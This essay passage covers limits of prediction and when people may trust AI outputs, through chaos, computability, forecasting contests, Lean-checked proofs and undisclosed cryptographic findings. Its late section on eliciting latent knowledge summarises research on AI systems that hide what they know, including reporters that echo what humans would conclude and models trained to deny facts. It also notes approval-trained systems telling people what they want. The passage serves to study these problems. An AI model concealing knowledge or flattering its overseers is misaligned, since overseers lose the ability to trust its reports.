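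It is therefore an open question whether the atmosphere is predictable a month ahead, and nobody knows how to find the right starting conditions in advance. Heninger and Johnson's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because even if the limit for weather is 30 days instead of ten, a superintelligence still can't promise the couple a dry wedding next year.

### Averages and steering

Heninger and Johnson accept that chaos leaves some things predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Madrid on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be hotter there than January. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that people have missed. In some chaotic systems, though, the averages change unpredictably or depend on how the system started, so even statistical predictions are unreliable.

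Their critics mostly object that prediction isn't the only way to get results. One reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball*, Heninger's post about the bouncing ball, replies that his calculation leaves out the player. A good player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, so the ball's unpredictability doesn't show that skill has a low ceiling. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another, which can swing chaotically but will stand upright if its support vibrates fast enough.

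In the discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter says chaotic systems can be steered, because a tiny push can have a large effect later. Steering can also require much less precision than prediction. Suppose someone balances a broom on her palm, and its lean doubles every half second. If she can correct it to within one degree every half second, it will never lean by more than two degrees, even though she couldn't have predicted where an uncorrected broom would be a minute later.

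Steering a chaotic system works only while the controller keeps watching and correcting it, as another commenter notes. It is much harder when someone else is working against the controller, especially if they can react faster. Many chaotic systems also have no convenient point at which to intervene. The couple can't control the weather, but they can hire a marquee so that the wedding can go ahead whether or not it rains.

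*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* also objects that if chaos made planning impossible, it would rule out human achievements too. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos would stop an AI system from outsmarting people, but Heninger and Johnson's main claim is narrower, that chaos limits performance on particular tasks. They are less convincing when they suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate, because even a salesman only needs to predict what usually works, not a customer's every thought.

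### What computers can't calculate

Laplace's intellect also had unlimited computing power. A real system must store its data in physical memory. If recording one particle takes at least one other particle, the system could never hold a complete record of the universe. It must also finish each prediction before the predicted event happens.

Counting possibilities can exaggerate this limit. A delivery van with 60 stops can visit them in more orders than there are atoms in the observable universe, but ordinary software can find the shortest route because it rules out huge numbers of orders at once. A superintelligence might find many more such shortcuts, but some processes may have none, and the only way to learn their outcome would be to work through every step.

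Three theorems from the 1930s set limits that faster computers can't remove:

- **The halting problem:** no program can correctly say, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that asks the checker about itself and then does the opposite.
- **Gödel's incompleteness theorem:** take any consistent set of axioms that includes basic arithmetic and that a program could list. Some statement about whole numbers can be neither proved nor disproved from those axioms.
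- **Tarski's undefinability theorem:** a formal language that can express basic arithmetic can't define truth for all its own sentences. That takes a richer language.

Gödel's result applies to people working from a set of axioms as well as to machines. His reasoning shows that the statement he constructed is true if the axioms are consistent, and a machine can prove that too. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that the statement itself is true, although a machine working from the axioms can't prove it. But the person would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and people have no special ability to see this. When people have good reasons to believe it, a machine can use the same reasons and work from a stronger set of axioms. The new set will have its own unprovable statement, which a person working from those axioms can't prove either.

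The halting problem limits people as well as AI systems, since nobody has a method that works for every program. Both can still know a great deal about particular programs. A checker can be right every time it gives an answer, as long as it sometimes returns "unknown" instead. The theorems rule out a method that always answers and is always correct, but people and AI systems can know many things without one.

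### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert has shown that Laplace's intellect would fail for a different reason if it were part of the universe it was predicting. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, treats anything that observes, predicts, remembers or controls as an "inference device". He starts with a set of possible histories of the whole universe and describes a device by two features:

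- its **setup** in each history, which includes the question it is considering;
- its **conclusion** in each history, which is either yes or no.

A device infers a fact, such as the state of the sky, if for every value the fact could have there is a setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Does it have this value?" Wolpert gives a tiny example with only three possible histories. Applied to the sky at the wedding, it looks like this:

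| History | Question | Device's answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| B | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| C | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

The device is right in every history, so it infers the state of the sky. In history B, it is right only because there is no possible history in which it considers that question and the sky is cloudy. Wolpert's standard counts even such accidental success, which makes it more striking that every device still fails on something.

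Any device can be asked a question about its own answer that it can't answer correctly: "Will your answer to this question be no?" If it answers yes, the right answer was no, and vice versa. This limit doesn't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or computing power, and it would hold even in a small, deterministic universe. Adding a second device to handle the questions the first can't answer doesn't produce a device that can infer everything, because the pair counts as one larger device with a question of its own that it can't answer correctly.

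Wolpert illustrates his other main result, which is about two devices, with Alice and Bob. Bob has to say whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice has to say whether Bob is answering no. If Alice answers yes, Bob is right only if he also answers yes, but then Alice is wrong. If Alice answers no, Bob is right only if he also answers no, but then Alice is wrong. So they can't both be right.

The proof requires the devices to be "distinguishable", meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. Suppose each could infer the other's conclusion. Then some setup of Bob's device would guarantee that his answer matches Alice's, and some setup of Alice's would guarantee that her answer is the opposite of Bob's. Because the devices are distinguishable, both setups can occur in the same history, where the two answers would have to be both the same and different. If the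 two setups could never occur together, there would be no contradiction.

These results limit real AI systems less than they may seem to. A device can't be guaranteed to answer every question correctly, but it may still be wrong only rarely. A second system could correctly answer the question that the first can't. A real system can also decline to answer, whereas the proof about a single device requires it to answer yes or no.

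They matter most where a prediction affects what it predicts, as with the bride's brother. Even then, an accurate prediction is sometimes possible. Suppose that 1,000 cars would cross a bridge if nobody published a forecast, and that every four cars in the forecast persuade one driver to go another way. A forecast of 1,000 would be wrong, since only 750 would cross, but a forecast of 800 would deter 200 drivers and come true. A yes-or-no forecast can't come true if the people who hear it always do the opposite. The result about two devices applies similarly to rivals. If one trading system profits by matching another's move and the other profits by avoiding a match, they can't both be guaranteed to predict each other.

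### Predicting people's lives

Unlike the brother, most people never hear a prediction about themselves or try to defeat one, but their lives are still hard to predict. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge in 2020. In the challenge, 160 teams used data on more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to try to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted.

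The data included nearly 13,000 variables, but the best predictions were poor. Their squared errors were only about 20% smaller than those from predicting the average for every family for school grades and material hardship, and about 5% smaller for the other four outcomes. The best models did only slightly better than a simple one with four variables. Accuracy depended much more on the family than on the method, so a better method applied to the same data might not have helped much.

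The challenge predates the current generation of AI systems and is only weak evidence of a general limit. A survey that ends at age nine can't include a teacher who inspires a child at 12 or a factory that closes when she is 14. A system with fresher and more detailed information might do much better, though some of the events that matter would still not have happened when it made the prediction.

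### The forecasting record in 2026

Forecasting contests test whether AI systems can predict public events, such as elections and wars, from up-to-date information. In September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). But the cup has only about fifty questions, and *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* had warned in July that luck plays a large part in any such contest.

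Metaculus also compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI forecasters, or bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score per question against the professionals, where zero would be a tie:

| Season | Bots' score | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
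| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, with ten forecasters on each team, is a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally good, since chance could hide a modest difference. On a leaderboard that ranked professionals and bots individually, professionals took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so adding more forecasters doesn't help if most of them are weaker.

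The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the ForecastBench test, also concluded in July that AI had probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, questions what some of those scores measure. On questions taken from prediction markets, the test gives forecasters the current market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse on these questions than the price they were given. None clearly beat the price, allowing for the few in such a large group that would beat it by luck. A system could therefore score well on these questions by copying the price.

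*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in tests about a year earlier, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts Alexander spoke to thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on these. Conditional questions matter more for decisions, because someone choosing a policy wants to know what will happen if she adopts it.

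### Ignorance or chance

When the best forecasters give an event a 70% chance, they may be missing something they could have found out, or there may be nothing more to find. The formula given earlier for the expected Brier score, (p − q)² + q(1 − q), has a term for each possibility. A better forecaster can reduce the first term to zero by matching the forecast p to the event's real chance q, but can't change the second.

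Nobody knows q for an election, because it happens only once. Alexander describes how researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can replay a saved game many times to see the range of outcomes. If one side wins 700 of 1,000 replays, a forecaster who had said 50% would have an expected score of 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from ignorance and 0.21 from chance. The researchers can also change one thing in the saved game and measure its effect.

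Even the 0.21 is chance only for someone who can't see how the game produces its random numbers. Computer games usually calculate them by a fixed rule, and anyone who knew the rule and its current state could predict every roll of the dice. Whether an error counts as ignorance or chance therefore depends on which facts the forecaster could have. If the universe is deterministic, Laplace's intellect would call all the remaining error ignorance. But for a system that has to measure the world from inside it, the weather on a particular day next year is, for forecasting purposes, a matter of chance.

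Nobody has found the limit of how well public events can be predicted. The professionals and the bots may have tied because both teams were close to that limit, or because both missed the same things. Likewise, the market prices that nobody clearly beat may reflect everything that can be known, or only what traders have thought of.

Forecasts about AI suggest that humans and AI systems can share a great deal of ignorance. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, which are famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and AI then solved one. Chance could explain one such error, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20, but it is a much less plausible explanation for errors in the same direction every year.

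The same may not be true of politics. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a well-known set of predictions, *What 2026 Looks Like*, and finds that most of the technical ones held up but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. That could be because politics depends more on chance, or because it gives forecasters no trend as steady as the growth of computing power. If a system with the same information as everyone else began to make better political predictions, that would show that some of the earlier error came from ignorance, but the lack of such a system wouldn't prove that the error came from chance.

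## When people are justified in accepting what an AI tells them

Suppose a village council wants to know whether its bridge can carry a 12-tonne fire engine. An AI system reads a survey of the bridge, does the calculations and says the bridge can. Nobody on the council is an engineer. Even if the answer is true and the system has good grounds for it, the councillors need their own justification for believing it.

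### Testimony or an instrument reading

The councillors would be relying on testimony if an engineer had told them the bridge was safe, and on an instrument if they had parked a loaded lorry on it and read a strain gauge. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) explains that people ask whether an instrument reads correctly, but with a speaker they also ask whether she is sincere and well placed to know, and they can challenge her or accept a retraction.

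The disagreement between Reid and Hume about whether hearers may trust a speaker without independent reasons therefore matters for AI too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes two versions of Hume's view that hearers need such reasons. The global version requires reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, while the local version requires reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. The global version suits AI badly because a system can be excellent on one subject and poor on another. On the local version, the council would need to find out how well the system does on old stone bridges.

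Critics find the local version too strict. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel seems justified in believing him, although she knows almost nothing about him. Reid explained this by saying that people naturally tend to tell the truth and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Neither point automatically applies to AI. A system's training determines how far it tends to tell the truth, and its false answers often sound just like its true ones. It therefore seems fair to ask for local reasons when much depends on the answer.

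Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, argues that neither category fits, because theories of instruments deal with signs such as a fuel gauge's needle, not with sentences, and theories of testimony assume a human speaker. He proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis, replies that such new concepts do little to answer the important questions, and recommends treating AI systems as if they were human testifiers, purely as a model. The thesis has a point, because calling the council's belief "technology-based" doesn't help the council decide whether to let the fire engine cross.

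### Whether someone has to take responsibility

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't give testimony at all. Their argument, which draws on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone who asserts a claim commits herself to defending it with reasons, and others may blame her if she had no good ones.
2. Only a being that others can hold responsible can make such a commitment.
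3. Nobody can hold a machine responsible, because nobody could make sense of punishing it or of its feeling remorse.
4. So machines can't assert anything.
5. So a machine's output gives people a reason for belief only if a person vouches for it.

Brandom describes a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. People can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as they could from a photocell. But the parrot isn't describing anything, and it doesn't grasp that red things have a colour or that they aren't green. Sparrow and Flenady think AI outputs are like the squawks. A person can vouch for a machine without being able to explain how it works, if she has seen it perform reliably over time and her peers trust her judgment.

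The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a reliable parrot's squawk is already a reason to believe that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady answer that whoever draws this conclusion is responsible for it. That settles whom to blame for a mistake, but the squawk can still be evidence. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) separates these two questions. It argues that assertion requires a cooperative speaker, but allows that something unable to assert may pass on knowledge in another way.

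*No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* (2026) likewise separates accepting responsibility for a claim from having grounds for it. If the council's clerk signs a form taking responsibility for the AI's answer about the bridge, the fire brigade has someone to sue but no more reason to trust the answer. An engineer's signature is better evidence, mainly because she could lose her licence and so has a reason to check.

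Unlike a gauge, which gives the same reading whatever its owner hopes for, an AI system trained on human approval may be more likely to call the bridge safe if the councillors seem to want that answer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes another problem, that a model inherits traces of people's testimony without their standing as testifiers. It predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice better than it preserves sources or reasons for doubt. If an engineer published a load limit and later withdrew it, a model might reproduce the limit without the withdrawal.

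### Opacity and computational reliabilism

An engineer who vouches for the system probably can't follow its calculations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all the parts of it that matter to justifying its result. He calls it essentially opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, say that to know the steps of a computation, a person must have access to them and be able to check them in the time available. A program that prints "hello world" isn't opaque to a programmer who knows every circuit in her computer. But a large language model typically takes more than a billion steps to produce a single word, and someone who checked one step a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to check a billion.

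Julian Newman objected that opacity is a symptom of bad engineering, since well-designed software comes in modules that people can inspect. Durán and Formanek replied that good engineering also hides details on purpose. Newman's objection is weaker still for language models, because training sets most of their parameters automatically and no engineer designed the result module by module.

Durán and Formanek's alternative is computational reliabilism, which adapts Goldman's theory to computers. People are justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable computational process, even one they can't follow. Evidence of reliability can come from four places:

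- verification, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation, which compares its results with measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks at whether different models give the same result;
- the history of successes and failures with the methods it uses;
- expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also want users to have reasons for trusting the methods of checking. Those reasons may need support in turn, and Durán and Formanek say they can't answer where this chain of reasons ends.

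The council could therefore ask how the system's answers for other bridges compared with load tests. Which bridges count as similar is a case of the generality problem. A good score isn't enough by itself, as Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* with the example of a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to sort identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its score of 0.954 is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, though Durán misreads it as meaning that the network was right about 95% of the time.

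When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, the network did no better than guessing, so it had probably found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. That doesn't show that faces reveal criminality, because if police and courts are more suspicious of certain faces, for example, the network could have learned whom they convict. Durán instead objects that criminality depends on laws and social conditions, which the network ignored. He concludes that reliability also requires a sound connection to what researchers know about the subject.

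A system may also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology had some success recommending cancer treatments in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to local doctors' best judgment. The doctors may sometimes have been wrong, but a Danish hospital couldn't rely on the American record alone.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes treating how well people and an AI system complement each other as a further sign of reliability. That sign depends on people keeping their skills. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* warns that reliable answers from AI remove the incentive to understand a subject. If engineers stop doing their own calculations, their approval of a system will become weaker evidence that it is reliable, even if the system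 hasn't changed.

### Beyond the track record

Durán treats reliability as a tendency to give true results, so a system could be reliable before anyone has tested it. But people need evidence of that tendency, and most of it comes from questions they can check. Two systems could have identical track records, each answering 98% of those questions correctly, even if one is right 98% of the time on questions too hard for anyone to check and the other is right 60% of the time.

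Examiners can extend an AI's track record a little by testing it on harder and harder questions. If its accuracy falls from 99% to 97% to 92%, they should expect it to fall further on questions too hard for them to check. If its accuracy stays level, that is encouraging, but it could still drop suddenly on those questions.

A track record matters much less when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced in July that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a scheme for signing digital messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green points out in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack takes a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK. Anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys, without trusting the model or Anthropic. A second result, a faster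 attack on a reduced version of the cipher AES, is harder to check, and Green suggests computer-checked proofs can help in such cases.

### Proofs that nobody can follow

Philosophers discussed computer proofs long before language models existed. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that belief in the theorem rested partly on empirical evidence that computers are reliable, because no mathematician could survey the whole proof.

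Tymoczko imagined a group of Martian mathematicians, one of whom is a genius called Simon. Simon's results are so good that the others begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, although people have better evidence for trusting computers.

Tyler Burge disagreed in 1998, arguing that people are entitled to accept a message they understand unless they have reason to doubt it, because an intelligible message is a sign of a rational source. In his view, reading the computer's output gives access to the proof, as reading a printed page does, but needn't be part of the justification. Burge's argument is hard to apply to a language model's unchecked proof, because people know that such models can write intelligible proofs that are wrong. It applies better to a program built only to check proofs.

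The best-known such program is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents it as an answer to the "trust bottleneck" that arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result. An author writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and Lean turns the proof into a detailed object called a proof term. A small program, the kernel, then checks that every step follows the rules. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) explains that users must trust the kernel but not whatever produced the proof. A proof that the kernel accepts is equally reliable whether it came from a famous mathematician or from an AI system that usually gets things wrong.

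Readers can easily check for some of the remaining risks by searching for two commands. The command "sorry", mentioned in noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* on a company's website, marks a gap in a proof and lets Lean accept everything built on it. Another command, "native_decide", leaves part of the checking to a program much larger than Lean's kernel.

It is harder to tell whether the formal statement says what its author meant. The twin prime conjecture, for example, says that for every number n there is a larger number p such that p and p + 2 are both prime. Suppose someone instead writes in Lean:

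For every n there is a p such that, if p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are both prime.

This looks similar but is trivially true. If p is 0, it is never larger than n, so the condition after "if" fails and the statement holds. Lean would correctly accept a proof of a few lines, and a careless reader might think Lean had confirmed the conjecture. Lean also can't check whether a proof about the council's bridge used the right thickness for the stone.

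### The results of October and November 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. About 45% of the manuscripts came with computer-checkable proof code, the Xena Project reported in November in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

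Three withdrawals in 722 is a low rate, but it includes only errors that someone noticed within a day. The papers without code also deserve more caution than the overall error rate would justify. Suppose that 10 of every 100 papers contain a false result, and that 45 state their results correctly in Lean with code that Lean accepts. All 10 papers with a false result would then be among the 55 without code, so about 18% of those would be wrong.

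On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an open problem since the late 1970s. Both come with Lean versions, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem concerns two numbers calculated from a square grid, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger grids, there is a shortcut for calculating the determinant. The theorem is that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

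An outsider has very good reason to accept this theorem. Specialists have known the correct statement for decades, so they can check the formal versions against it. If the two companies wrote those versions separately, the same mistranslation is unlikely to appear in both.

Accepting a theorem is different from understanding why it is true. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. This is no reason to doubt a checked proof, but a mathematician who knows only that Lean has verified it may be unable to explain it or use its ideas elsewhere.

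### Claims with withheld evidence

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Unlike Anthropic in July, they published nothing that outsiders could check. They did not name the algorithms affected, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, because the details could help attackers.

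Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed a discovery of this kind. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery "new" and "valid" on 3 December. He was responding to a warning the day before from the US National Security Agency (NSA), and the companies say that this warning referred to their findings. The announcement contains several claims, and the public support for them varies:

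| Claim | Who supports it publicly |
|---|---|
| There is a new and valid discovery about algorithms now in use | The companies and the British agency; the NSA also reports recent discoveries |
| The discoveries came from AI companies | The companies and the NSA |
| The two companies found weaknesses separately | The companies |
| There is no immediate threat to the public | The companies, and the US and British agencies in similar words |
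| Which algorithms have the weaknesses | Nobody |

An outsider is justified in believing the first claim. The British agency has the expertise to judge it and would embarrass itself by confirming a false claim. But its support may not be independent. It learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Martin doesn't say how the agency checked the claim. If the agency only repeated the American assessment, it added little evidence beyond its opinion that the assessment was trustworthy.

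The claim of separate discovery has weaker support, since companies benefit from seeming capable and Whitehouse left it to the NSA to answer questions about who made the discovery. The reassurance is also less certain than the discovery, because officials might want to prevent panic even if the danger were greater. Both companies are moving their own systems to newer cryptography by mid-2027, years earlier than planned, which is some evidence that they aren't bluffing because the move is expensive.

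A company can sometimes demonstrate an ability without revealing its method. If it could break a particular cipher, outsiders could send it messages encrypted with that cipher and see whether it recovers the contents. This test would reveal which cipher is weak, though, and it wouldn't work for a weakness that falls short of a practical attack. A bank doesn't need to be certain that a warning about its cryptography is right before acting on it. Even a modest probability can justify replacing old cryptography early if doing so costs much less than a successful attack.

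### Eliciting latent knowledge

A proof checker or a track record doesn't help much if a system knows about a danger that people can't see and doesn't report it. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, describes this problem using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system controls the vault's machinery and predicts what a camera will show after each possible action. The owner approves an action if the predicted footage shows that the diamond is safe.

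A thief could take the diamond and stick a photograph of it over the lens. To predict the footage, the system may have to work out what the thief will do, but the footage itself will look fine. The owner therefore wants to ask whether the diamond is still there. She trains an additional part, called the reporter, to answer questions using the system's internal states, and rewards it when its answers match those of human examiners. Training could produce either of two reporters:

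- The direct translator answers according to what the system itself has worked out.
- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and answers that.

If the examiners are right in every training case, both reporters get perfect scores. They differ only when something fools people, in which case the translator reports that the diamond is gone and the simulator reports that it is safe. If tricks had fooled the examiners in some training cases, the simulator would score better than the translator, because its answers would match the examiners' mistakes. Collecting more examples doesn't help if people label them in the same way.

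The report considers many remedies, such as favouring simpler or faster reporters, and describes how training might still produce a human simulator despite each one. The center paid prizes for new proposals in 2022, but none solved the problem in general.

Other researchers have looked for the knowledge directly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Truth probes could often still recover the right answer. The best method closed 89% of the gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, but only 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. This drop is worrying because people most need the method for questions too hard for them to label. Another reason for caution is that Cooney's lie detectors did much worse on models that believed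 the opposite of what they said.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they knew it. One of the most effective ways to get a model to reveal the fact was to write the first few words of its reply and let it continue. This shows that simple methods can uncover some secrets, but the researchers knew what each model was hiding, so they could tell when they had succeeded. Someone who doesn't already know what an AI is hiding can't check the result this way.

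Another approach is to compare what a system says with what it does. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decisions are consistent with the probabilities it reports. Suppose the vault's system reports a 99% chance that the diamond is safe, but pays for a search that would be worthwhile only if the chance were below 80%. The owner should then doubt the report. Consistency is weaker evidence for trusting a report, because a system that based both its reports and its decisions on a simulation of a person's view would be consistent even when that view was wrong.

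### Agreement between models

The council might put its question to several AI systems and trust them if they agree. This works less well if the systems learned from the same text, as with the two models asked about Harstad's birth. Suppose this text supports the wrong answer to 10% of yes-or-no questions, and every model repeats the error. On the rest, each model is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. One model will be right 81% of the time, and the majority of three about 87%. Adding more models cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 90%.

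*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If wrong answers had been spread evenly over three options, they would have matched a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. This could be partly because strong models miss only the hardest or most misleading questions.

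In Durán and Formanek's account of robustness, a result shared by different models is good evidence if the models differ enough in structure. Models that differ only in their settings or starting conditions don't count. One of their examples compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that follows individual people and one that divides the population into groups. Agreement between them suggests that a result doesn't come from the design of either one. But both simulations had the same starting conditions, so their agreement can't show that those conditions were right.

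For the same reason, the council would learn more from a second surveyor's measurements than from showing the first survey to three AI systems, and still more from a load test.

### Proposals for trustworthy epistemic agents

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), Marchal, Chan and other researchers at Google consider systems that pursue knowledge without continuous human supervision and influence what people believe. They ask what would make such agents trustworthy, setting aside whether the agents have justified beliefs. They argue that an agent must show competence, make claims that others can test and refute, and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. They also want technical systems that record where information came from.

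Provenance records would make the systems' agreement easier to interpret, because the council could see that all three had relied on one survey. Epistemic virtue is harder to test. Developers can train a system to express doubt and cite sources, but a human simulator could learn to do both whenever a person would expect it. *No Certificate, No Categorical Speech Act* proposes that in high-stakes uses, a system should make a flat statement only if it has a certificate giving grounds that people can contest. The paper notes that a system may be able to certify its computation and still lack grounds for its public claim. A certificate for a claim about the bridge would therefore have to cover the survey as well as the arithmetic.

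Marchal and colleagues worry that people will lose skills by relying on such agents, and that human review of the agents' work will become obsolete. They propose "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect people's resilience. For example, a county could have some engineers assess a few bridges each year without AI, then compare their conclusions with the system's. Where the two disagreed, a load test could show which was right.
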